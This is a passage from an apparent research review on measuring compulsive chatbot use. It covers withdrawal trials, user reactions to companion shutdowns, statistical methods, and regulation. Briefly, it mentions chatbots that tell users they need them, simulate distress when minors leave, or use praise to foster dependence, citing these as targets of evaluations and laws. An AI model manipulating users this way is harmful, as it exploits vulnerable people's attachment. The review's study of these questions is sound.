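Experiments that make chatbots less convenient have had aims other than measuring loss of control. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people completed short writing tasks with six kinds of obstacle, such as having to hold down four keys to read a reply. All six increased time and effort and made people feel more ownership of their writing. Chen and Gero wanted people to think more, not to use chatbots less, and they rejected long delays because these might feel like a punishment. They did not test whether people could stop when they wanted to.

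The evidence on failed attempts to cut down or stop comes mainly from users who already see themselves as having a problem. In the Reddit posts that Shen and colleagues analysed, most users tried to reduce or stop their use, with mixed results. One had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and conversations and still could not stop. For people who used chatbots for escapist role-play, switching to another activity, such as writing stories or drawing, seemed to work better than simply trying to quit. Survey answers are harder to interpret, because in the longitudinal study described earlier, the sense of failing to cut down rose only among people who kept to their usual use.

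Some users have joined abstinence groups such as Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA). ITAA's questions for people worried about their AI use include whether they set limits and then break them, and whether a quick check turns into hours. K-News' *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026) summarises a Wired report that growing numbers of chatbot users have been coming to ITAA, though Wired gave no figures. ITAA holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week, but these cover every kind of technology. Lenta.ru's *Зависимые от ИИ начали собираться на встречи анонимных нейроголиков* (2026) reports that more than 40 people joined one online meeting that a Wired journalist attended.

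These groups show that some people seek help to stop using AI, but attendance doesn't measure how common this is. ITAA also counts social media feeds and games that rely on AI as possible AI addictions, so even a full membership count would not separate out the people whose problem is with chatbots. Members could still help testers by describing how they get around their own limits, for example by switching to another product or telling themselves that a conversation is for work.

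## Withdrawal when access stops

People who lose access to a chatbot sometimes report feeling anxious, restless or bereaved. These feelings could be withdrawal, but they could also be grief for a companion, frustration at losing a useful tool or anger at the company. To tell these apart, a tester needs to track how people feel from before they stop using the chatbot until after they start again.

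### The time course of withdrawal

Withdrawal from a drug follows a recognisable course. Smokers who quit usually become irritable and restless within a day, feel worst during the first week and recover over the next few weeks. Smoking a cigarette quickly relieves the symptoms. If stopping a chatbot causes withdrawal, users' symptoms should start soon after they stop, peak, fade gradually without the product, and ease quickly if they start using it again.

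A tester could look for this pattern in regular users of a companion product:

1. **Measure a baseline.** For a week, before people know which group they will be in, ask them four times a day to rate their irritability, anxiety, low mood and urge to use the product from 0 to 100.
2. **Assign abstinence at random.** Ask half to stop using all chatbots for 14 days and the other half to carry on as usual. Tell everyone that their companion and its memories will still be there afterwards.
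3. **Continue the ratings** in both groups, at the same times of day.
4. **Check for cheating and substitutes.** Log chatbot use on every device and ask what people are doing instead. Someone who secretly switches to another companion may feel fine for the same reason as a smoker who switches brands.
5. **Restore access early for some.** On the third day, give the product back to a random third of those abstaining.
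6. **Follow up** for at least two weeks after everyone has access again.

Suppose the average irritability ratings are as follows, leaving out the people who got the product back early:

| | Before | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | 20 | 32 | 41 | 30 | 22 |
| Using as usual | 20 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Difference | 0 | 11 | 21 | 11 | 2 |

A tester who asked only on day 14 would find a difference of 2 points and might conclude that stopping was painless. Some people need to get the product back near the peak of distress, because by day 14 there would be little left for it to relieve. If their irritability drops from 41 to 24 by the evening of the day they get it back, while people still without it stay near 41, the product has relieved the symptoms.

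Participants know they are abstaining and may report feeling worse because they expect to. A third group could give up something else they enjoy, such as a favourite game, for the same two weeks. If this group's distress ratings rise just as much, the distress is probably a general reaction to giving up a pleasure. Testers should also screen out people in crisis and let anyone resume use at any time.

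### Phones, social media and games

The closest match to this design is *Smartphone Restriction and Its Effect on Subjective Withdrawal Related Scores* (Eide, Aarestad and colleagues, 2018), which studied 72 hours of restricted smartphone use. According to *Problematic Smartphone Use Leads to Behavioral and Cognitive Self-Control Deficits*, the 127 participants were in either a restricted or a control group, and completed scales of withdrawal, fear of missing out and mood three times a day. Restriction increased withdrawal symptoms and fear of missing out.

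Three days is long enough to detect the start of withdrawal but may be too short to show it fading. Fear of missing out is also a reasonable response when friends can't reach you. In *Over-connected?*, an interview study of working adults in China, an employee who travelled a lot described becoming very nervous after an hour without a signal, because colleagues or parents might be trying to call about an emergency. A tester could give people a basic phone that takes calls. If they remain just as anxious, worry about emergencies was not the main cause.

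Some studies use far shorter breaks. *Studies on the Relationship between Social Anxiety and Excessive Smartphone Use* tested 60 students with a 90-minute break, the length of a university lecture. It suggests that people who seek excitement may use their phones more excessively after a break because they were bored. Boredom can start within minutes, so such a short test cannot easily distinguish it from withdrawal.

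Longer breaks from social media have often left people better off. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the Stanford-led experiment described earlier, cites studies in which people who deactivated their accounts spent more time socializing offline and reported greater well-being. It also cites an experiment by Castelo and colleagues in which blocking mobile internet on smartphones improved attention, mental health and well-being. These results are evidence against lasting distress, but people could still have had a few difficult days at the start.

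Withdrawal is one of the proposed DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder, but the World Health Organization does not include it in its description of gaming disorder. Finding no withdrawal in a chatbot trial would therefore not rule out compulsive use.

### The Stanford experiment

The Stanford-led team published the first large test of what happens when regular users of AI assistants stop using them. The team randomly assigned 306 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and a control group of 319 to do so for one day. Dolan (2026) explains in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the control group's break was meant to disguise the study's aim and keep dropout similar in the two groups. People who complied received a bonus of $80 for the 14-day break or $5.71 for the one-day break.

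Participants used ChatGPT mainly as a tool. About 84% named productivity as their most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. The table compares how much the two groups changed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Two-week break compared with one-day break | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
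| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The two-week break also had no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being. The fall in loneliness was small, but the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. When the researchers asked people on the two-week break how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI.

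These results make severe, lasting withdrawal unlikely for most people in the study. But the experiment was not designed to detect withdrawal, and it recorded some kinds of relevant evidence better than others.

**Urges.** The outcomes listed in the paper do not include craving or urges to use AI.

The main mood analysis used longer surveys, the first of which came about three days into the break, so it could have missed a dip in mood confined to the first two days. Participants also rated their mood in 11 short daily surveys, which could reveal such a dip. However, if both groups started their breaks on the same day, comparing them on that day would show little because everyone was abstaining.

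**Lapses.** Among people who completed the final survey, 19% of those on the long break and 8% of those on the short one used AI during the break. If the long-break group had lapsed at the short-break group's daily rate, only about 29% would have lasted 14 days without a lapse (0.916¹⁴), but 81% did. Abstaining may have become easier after the first day, or the $80 bonus may have motivated people to continue. The browser extension recorded the date of each person's first detected lapse, so the researchers could check whether lapses clustered early. It could not detect use of another company's app on a phone, so those lapses would have been missed unless the person admitted them.

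**Dropout.** In the long-break group, 14% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the control group. If abstinence had been unbearable, the long-break group should have had the higher dropout rate. However, people in that group had much more money at stake. If everyone who dropped out of it had also lapsed, its compliance rate would fall from 81% to 70%.

If the break had caused withdrawal, people might have used AI heavily once it ended. Two weeks after the experiment, the long-break group reported spending less time on AI than the control group, but the usage records that 326 people chose to share showed no significant difference between the groups.

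The results apply mainly to people who use an assistant for practical tasks and are willing to stop for $40 a week. A similar trial with daily users of a companion product could have a very different result.

### When companies remove or change a companion

Company decisions and technical failures can cut off access without warning, including for people who would never volunteer for a trial with a planned break. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people felt less loss when researchers warned them that an immersive AI conversation was about to end. A planned break may therefore cause less distress than a sudden loss of access.

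The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023. Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the coming closure and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Many users who contacted her expressed deep grief, although they understood that the companion was not a real person. Do and colleagues report that most of the 58 users in her study described the loss as a complex emotional and technological event, often as a kind of death, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

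In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion app after an order from Italy's data protection authority. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
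| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts containing the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the change probably caused the reaction. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 to losing it altogether. But users could still talk to their companions, so these posts are weak evidence of what happens when people stop using the product.

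When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the earlier model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English ones expressed attachment to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would end developers' access that February.

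Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, tracked sentiment on a forum for people with AI partners. Sentiment changed little immediately after GPT-5's release but then began to decline slowly. Withdrawal would more likely cause a sharp early reaction followed by recovery. Some users preferred GPT-5, and others moved their companions to rival products such as Claude or Grok, which may have reduced any withdrawal.

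Temporary outages are better suited to detecting withdrawal because the companion usually comes back unchanged. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study of a Character.AI community on Reddit with about 2.5 million members. During a June outage, posting rose to more than 30 times the average of about 33 posts an hour. Many posts during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some users reported losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities.

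These posts are the most direct evidence of withdrawal from a companion product, because the symptoms appeared while people were cut off. But AISI does not say what share of posts described symptoms, and many people may have posted just to ask whether the site was down. An outage is also too short to show whether the distress fades without the product.

### Analysing a loss as an interrupted time series

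An interrupted time series compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend would have predicted. Do and colleagues used a model that can be simplified to:

level = starting level + trend × day + background changes + jump + change in trend × days since the event

The jump and the change in trend apply only after the event. Suppose 4% of posts on a companion forum normally express anxiety. On the day the product closes, the share rises to 7%, then falls by 0.5 percentage points a day. The jump is 3 points, and the share returns to 4% after six days. If anxiety rose by 1 point on an unrelated forum on the same day, perhaps because of alarming news, only about 2 points of the jump would be due to the closure.

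Do and colleagues applied their model to 19 events, including changes at several companion products, using about 7.1 million posts and comments. They compared the 90 days before each event with the 14 days after it, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for background changes. After an average event, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, of stress by 5.8% and of suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These changes are modest, since a 10.1% rise in the odds would increase a 4% share of anxious posts to about 4.4%.

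The increase in stress then faded by about 0.4% a day, and at that rate would disappear in about 15 days. This resembles the course of withdrawal, but the estimate of the decline is uncertain, and people also gradually stop discussing old news. Reactions were stronger after events that removed or restricted something users relied on for the relationship. The odds of loneliness rose about 35% more after these events than after others.

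The researchers generally required a documented negative reaction to include an event, except when users had lost access completely. This probably makes the average reaction look stronger than it would across all product changes.

A tester could model each type of loss differently:

| Loss | Dates or times to model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Soulmate's closure | The announcement and the closure about a week later | The app never came back, so nobody can test for relief |
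| Replika's change | The removal in February and the offer to restore the feature to earlier users in March | The companion was still available throughout |
| GPT-4o's removal | The removal, the temporary return and the final retirement | Users could switch to other models |
| Service outages | The start and end of each outage, to the hour | Distress has little time to peak or fade |

The Replika and GPT-4o cases are useful because users regained access. If distress came mainly from losing the feature or model, it should fall soon after users get it back. Outages happen repeatedly, so a tester can check whether distress follows the same pattern each time and whether longer outages cause more distress.

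### Why forum posts over-represent the distressed

Losing access can change who posts as well as how people feel. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, and 500 of them feel anxious on any given day. Normally, 1% of members post once each day, whatever their mood, so 5 of the 100 posts come from anxious members. During an outage, 20% of the anxious members post once, but still only 1% of the others do, which makes 100 posts from anxious members and 95 from the rest. The share of posts from anxious members has risen from 5% to 51%, although nobody has become more anxious.

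The people who post are also a small minority of users. The Replika posts came from 3,784 people, while the app had about 2.5 million active users. During the Character.AI outage, about 1,000 posts in an hour would be from 0.04% of the community's members, even if each post came from a different person.

Forum posts can also understate distress. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that society doesn't recognise grief for an AI, so users may play down their feelings to avoid judgement. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that even in a forum for people with AI partners, 71% of posts mentioned no harms.

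A tester can partly correct for these problems by following the same accounts before and after they lose access, but this still misses people who say nothing. A better approach is to recruit a random sample of users in advance and send them the same short survey every day. When an outage happens, the tester will already have baseline ratings and can hear from people who would never post about it.

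### Telling withdrawal from grief, inconvenience and anger

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of companion users and defines withdrawal much as the components model does, as any unpleasant feelings when an activity stops. This definition covers almost any reaction to losing something valuable. The table lists observations that would help a tester tell these reactions apart.

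| Reaction | What the person has lost | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The activity | A similar product brings quick relief; otherwise, distress peaks and then fades |
| Grief | A particular companion | An equally capable replacement brings little relief |
| Inconvenience | Help with a task | Distress ends when the person finishes the task another way |
| Anger | Trust in the company | A deliberate removal upsets people more than an accidental outage of the same length |
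| Return of an earlier problem | Relief from existing anxiety or loneliness | Symptoms return to their level before the person first used the product and do not fade |

The replacement test is especially useful for companion products. Suppose a tester pauses everyone's companion for three days, then gives one group their own companion back, a second group a new one with a different name and personality, and a third group none. If average distress in the three groups is then 20, 38 and 40, people mainly miss their own companion. If it is 20, 22 and 40, they mainly miss having a companion to talk to, which fits withdrawal better. Loneliness could produce the same result, so the tester should also check whether distress fades over time in the group with no companion.

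Much of the evidence from permanent losses looks more like grief or anger than withdrawal. Soulmate users tried to recreate particular companions, and far more Replika posts mentioned refunds than mental health problems. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion, grieved after an update made it colder, and then stopped using it completely. A person in withdrawal would be more likely to seek the product or something like it.

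Outage reports fit withdrawal better, but they can be ambiguous too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find a companion site unavailable. The panic might have been withdrawal, fear that the companion was gone for good, or anxiety that the user normally managed by talking to it. Ratings from before the outage and after the site returned would help distinguish these explanations.

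The same person can have more than one reaction to losing access. A freelance writer who relies on ChatGPT for work and talks to it at night might be frustrated during the day and restless in the evening. A tester should therefore ask about each feeling separately and record what the person was trying to do at the time.

### Imagined and actual loss

Many questionnaires ask people how they would feel without a product. In *Measuring problematic smartphone use among students using the Smartphone Addiction Scale*, 70% of participants agreed that they would be unable to tolerate not having a smartphone, but most disagreed with an item about feeling impatient. A student might find life without a phone intolerable because they need it for banking and coursework, but feel no distress when it is in another room.

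More specific questions can separate some of these reactions. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion, favourite app and other things no longer existed. Users expected to be about equally disappointed by losing Replika and their favourite app (75 out of 100 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than any of the other products, though less than a pet (75). This is evidence of attachment, not withdrawal. The researchers recruited through Replika's official online communities, so the sample probably contained unusually devoted users.

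People asked to imagine losing a product may exaggerate how bad it would be, or not realise how much they rely on it until it is gone. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reports that a model change made some companion users realise how dependent they were. Kirk and colleagues' measure of separation distress falls between imagined and actual loss, because people rated their sadness as the conversations ended, before they had spent much time without the chatbot.

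No published study appears to have compared how chatbot users expect to feel if they lose access with how they feel when they do. A tester could add this comparison to an abstinence trial by asking everyone beforehand how irritable they expect to be on days 1, 3, 7 and 14. Suppose people rate their irritability at 20 out of 100 before stopping and expect it to reach 70 on day 3, but it reaches only 35. A questionnaire about imagined loss would then overstate their withdrawal, showing a rise of 50 points instead of 15. If the people who predicted the largest rises also had the largest ones, the questionnaire could still help identify who is likely to find stopping hardest.

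## Judging whether the results show compulsive use

A trial may show that one version of a chatbot makes people pay more, feel worse without it and use it for longer than they planned. Any one of these results could have a harmless explanation, because people also pay for useful tools and miss good company. Before deciding whether the use is compulsive, a tester needs to check that the measures agree with each other, then look for a combination of results that usefulness or affection cannot explain.

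### Whether the measures agree

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod check in 1959. A tester measures several traits, each with at least two methods, and compares the correlations. Two measures of compulsive use should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of usefulness, loneliness or total use. The methods should be as different as possible, such as a questionnaire and a usage log.

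Suppose 500 users answer questions about failing to control their chatbot use. The tester also calculates how much each person's use exceeds the amount they wanted. The table shows two possible sets of correlations.

| Pair of measures | If the check succeeds | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failed-control score and overrun | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Failed-control score and usefulness rating | 0.15 | 0.30 |
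| Failed-control score and loneliness score | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Overrun and number of tasks completed | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the right-hand column, the questionnaire mostly reflects loneliness and the overrun mostly reflects workload, so neither would be good evidence of compulsion.

It is better to compare overrun with wanted use than with total use, because total use includes the overrun. For example, if wanted use has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, overrun has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the two are unrelated, overrun will still have a correlation of 0.45 with total use (20 ÷ √(40² + 20²)).

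Random error also makes correlations look weaker than they are. To correct for this, a tester can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, a week of overrun data has a reliability of 0.4, and the observed correlation between them is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.50.

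Researchers have reported only some of the correlations that this check needs for AI products:

| Comparison | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Two questionnaires on AI dependence | Reported for the Turkish ChatGPT scale, but both use the same method |
| Questionnaire and mood or sleep problems | Correlations of about 0.4 among Chinese pupils |
| Questionnaire and usefulness | Coefficient of 0.30 among Chinese students |
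| Questionnaire and recorded time | Weak in the MIT and OpenAI trial, at about 0.11 after adjustment for earlier scores |
| Sadness at the end and choosing to say goodbye | Clearly related in the UK trial, but both may reflect attachment |
| Questionnaire and overrun | Not measured in any of these studies |
| Purchase task or optional limits and any other measure | Apparently none, because no published study seems to have used either with chatbots |

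Vasiliu adds that in the original study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, scores rose with both time spent and depression. These results come from different scales and samples, so they can't be combined into one check. So far they are discouraging, because scores seem to follow mood and usefulness at least as closely as they do recorded behaviour.

### Three invented products

Suppose a tester runs four-week trials of three products: a useful assistant, a comforting companion and a companion that induces compulsive use. The table shows how much each product raises each measure compared with a plain version of itself.

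| Measure | Useful assistant | Comforting companion | Compulsive companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a user would spend in a week | +$20 | +$8 | +$8 |
| Wanting, out of 100 | +15 | +20 | +20 |
| Liking, out of 100 | +2 | +12 | +2 |
| Daily overrun | +20 minutes | +2 minutes | +20 minutes |
| Users who accept a daily limit | +1 percentage point | +15 points | +15 points |
| Irritability on day 3 of a break, out of 100 | +10 | +20 | +20 |
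| Sleep lost on weeknights | +15 minutes | None | +15 minutes |

Demand alone would make the assistant look the most addictive, because its users earn money with it. Wanting, irritability and acceptance of limits don't distinguish the two companions, because people grow fond of the comforting one and miss it during a break, and some accept a limit as a precaution.

Overrun and lost sleep don't distinguish the assistant from the compulsive companion. Work often takes longer than people expect, and the assistant's users sometimes stay up to finish it, then catch up on sleep at the weekend. Wanting also rises much more than liking for both products. People can want a tool more as they learn what it can do, without enjoying it more.

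Overrun and acceptance of a limit are the most informative combination, because only the compulsive companion raises both. The assistant's users overrun but see no reason to restrict themselves, and the comforting companion's users accept limits but overrun little. Irritability and lost sleep would also distinguish the compulsive companion in this table, but a worker who lost access to a tool just before a deadline could easily show both.

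The main result should be the share of people who show both signs under each version. The tester can't tell from two separate averages whether the same people show both. If 30% of users regularly overrun and 30% accept a limit, anywhere from none to 30% could do both. If the two were unrelated, about 9% would do both (0.3 × 0.3).

### Averages and the people they hide

Suppose every user of one product overruns by 5 minutes a day. With another product, 95% of users don't overrun at all and 5% overrun by 100 minutes. The average is 5 minutes for both, but only the second product has users with large overruns. The average change can even be zero when a product seriously harms some users. If 90% of users sleep 5 minutes more and 10% sleep 45 minutes less, average sleep stays the same.

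Allcott and colleagues found a similar spread in people's views of their phones. Most participants felt their smartphone made their life better, but 19% felt it made their life worse. About 42% did not want to change how much they used it, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

To describe the most affected users, a tester should report:

- the share of each group whose overrun exceeds 30, 60 and 120 minutes a day, with these thresholds chosen before the trial
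- the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of overrun
- how many weeks people stayed above each threshold, since anyone can have one bad week
- what the extra use displaced, such as sleep, work or time with family

These figures need a margin of error. Suppose 40 of 800 users of a warm version overrun by more than an hour a day, compared with 16 of 800 users of a plain one. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 4.8. The 99th percentile would be much less certain, because only eight people in each group are above it.

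The tester should report results separately for vulnerable groups. If a warm version adds 12 minutes of overrun among people with a history of depression and 4 minutes among everyone else, and the first group makes up a tenth of users, the overall average is only 4.8 minutes. The tester should report the 8-minute difference between the groups and its margin of error. A statistically significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't establish a difference between them, because that can happen when the groups differ only in size. The tester should also list every group they compared, since one of many comparisons may look striking by chance.

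### Whether to require harm

A user can regularly break their own plans without obvious harm. Vasiliu reserves the term "problematic use" for patterns that involve distress or impaired functioning, so it would not apply to this user. Requiring harm prevents testers from treating enthusiasm as an illness. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 41% of participants often or always had at least one of the more severe signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or failing to cut down, but more than half of them did not say their phone made their life worse.

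People can also use a product more than they would like and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems with social media cost American users about $20.3 billion a year, but they also cite estimates that a single platform gives users yearly benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

The main argument against requiring evidence of harm is that harm can take years to appear. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes a woman who used social media compulsively as a small child and testified about the harm when she was 20. A test that required such evidence would be no use as a warning. Serious harm may also be too rare for a small trial to detect.

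The evidence needed should depend on the decision. Loss of control is enough to justify a warning or turning off a notification, because a mistake would cost users little. Banning a product or telling someone they have a disorder requires evidence of harm. A tester can make both kinds of decision possible by reporting loss of control and harm separately:

| Loss of control | Harm | Reasonable verdict |
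|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The product causes compulsive use, and its users are being harmed |
| Rises | No clear change | The product causes compulsive use; follow users for longer to look for harm |
| No clear change | Rises | Interview users to find out whether they are continuing despite the harm |
| Any meaningful rise ruled out | Any meaningful rise ruled out | No sign of compulsive use over this period |
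| Too uncertain to tell | Too uncertain to tell | Inconclusive, not safe |

### Developers' evaluations of emotional reliance

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its joint research with MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. It now tests for emotional reliance before releasing models. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment, but says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

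OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations. Its automated graders rated 97% of the replies as meeting the company's standards, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared replies to similar conversations found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71–77% of judgements across all the mental health topics they reviewed, so the standard is somewhat uncertain.

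These evaluations measure the model's replies and don't track users' behavior. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines the main measure as whether a reply avoids content that the company's policies prohibit, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* system card includes it among the standard checks before release. Such a check is quick and can catch a model that tells users it needs them. But every reply could pass while notifications, memory features or the pleasure of talking to the model kept people up late.

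In an example OpenAI published, a user says they prefer talking to AI. The model replies that they deserve connection with other people too, but the reply also includes a question about what makes these conversations feel easier, which invites another message. The reply may be good advice, but only a trial could show whether it helps people stop when they want to. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new evaluations that simulate longer conversations. These could reveal a model that gradually encourages dependence, but they can't measure whether real people stay up past their bedtime to keep chatting.

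### The verdict against Meta

In K.G.M. v. Meta, a California jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. News reports often describe the case as being about addiction. The seven questions in the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta do not mention addiction or compulsive use. They ask whether:

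- Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.
- Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it
- Meta failed to warn users adequately when a reasonable company would have done so, and this was a substantial factor in the harm

The jury answered yes to all seven questions, and Good Morning America reports that jurors split 10–2 on each. These answers establish negligence and harm to one person, but not that Meta deliberately made Instagram addictive, which is what Allcott and colleagues' summary of the case suggests.

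The verdict therefore gives testers no threshold for compulsive use. In a similar case about a chatbot, a randomised trial could help show that the design was dangerous and that the company should have known. The trial alone could not show that the design harmed a particular plaintiff, because that person might have had the same problems with a plainer version.

### The European Commission's findings

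The European Commission comes closer to naming measures in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It criticises features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission says TikTok disregarded "important indicators of compulsive use", including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The announcement does not give a threshold for either.

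App opens and night-time use are both easy to log. Night-time use is better evidence of compulsive use because it may displace sleep, whereas someone might open an app 40 times a day to answer messages from colleagues. Neither indicator shows whether people meant to use the app less.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, which "do not lead to a meaningful reduction" in use. Economists use a similar test of limits, but the Commission does not define a meaningful reduction. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, where researchers helped people set limits, the limits cut use by 16%. The Commission judged Meta's tools using company data and internal documents that outside testers rarely see.

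Both findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms its finding against Meta, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the findings against it "categorically false" (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the finding against Meta has a "contestable legal basis". A further step against TikTok in November concerned the risk of exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, which a feed could do without causing compulsive use (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

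### Rules in China and US states

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must not induce emotional dependency or addiction, or design services to replace real social interaction. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must remind them that they are talking to an AI and display a notice after every two consecutive hours of use. The rules cover companion products but exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions.

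Latham & Watkins' article-by-article summary lists no method for recognising those signs. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, but a company could report long sessions without finding out whether users wanted them. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue that the rules need clearer definitions and a system for testing risks in advance, and that companies should consider users' mental condition when identifying vulnerable people.

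The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbot companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but does not require such methods for measuring dependence. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The enacted law omits this requirement.

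Washington and Oregon went further in 2026 with laws that, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), extend regulation to design and efforts to increase engagement. Washington's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists examples, including excessive praise, discouraging breaks and replies designed to promote emotional dependence. The list includes no measure of dependence and focuses on what a reply is designed to do, not on whether users become dependent.

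Some of these techniques are much easier to test for than others. In Oregon, a chatbot must not simulate emotional distress when a minor wants to end a conversation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). A tester can say goodbye 1,000 times from accounts registered to minors and count the replies that break this rule. Testing for "excessive" praise would first require an agreed limit. Before Washington's bill became law, Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticised its vague definitions and called for objective requirements that companies can test.

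The clearest numbers in these laws are the intervals between required reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that several states require companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI, while Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. A teenager who plans to talk for 30 minutes each night but stays for 50 would not get a reminder under either rule.
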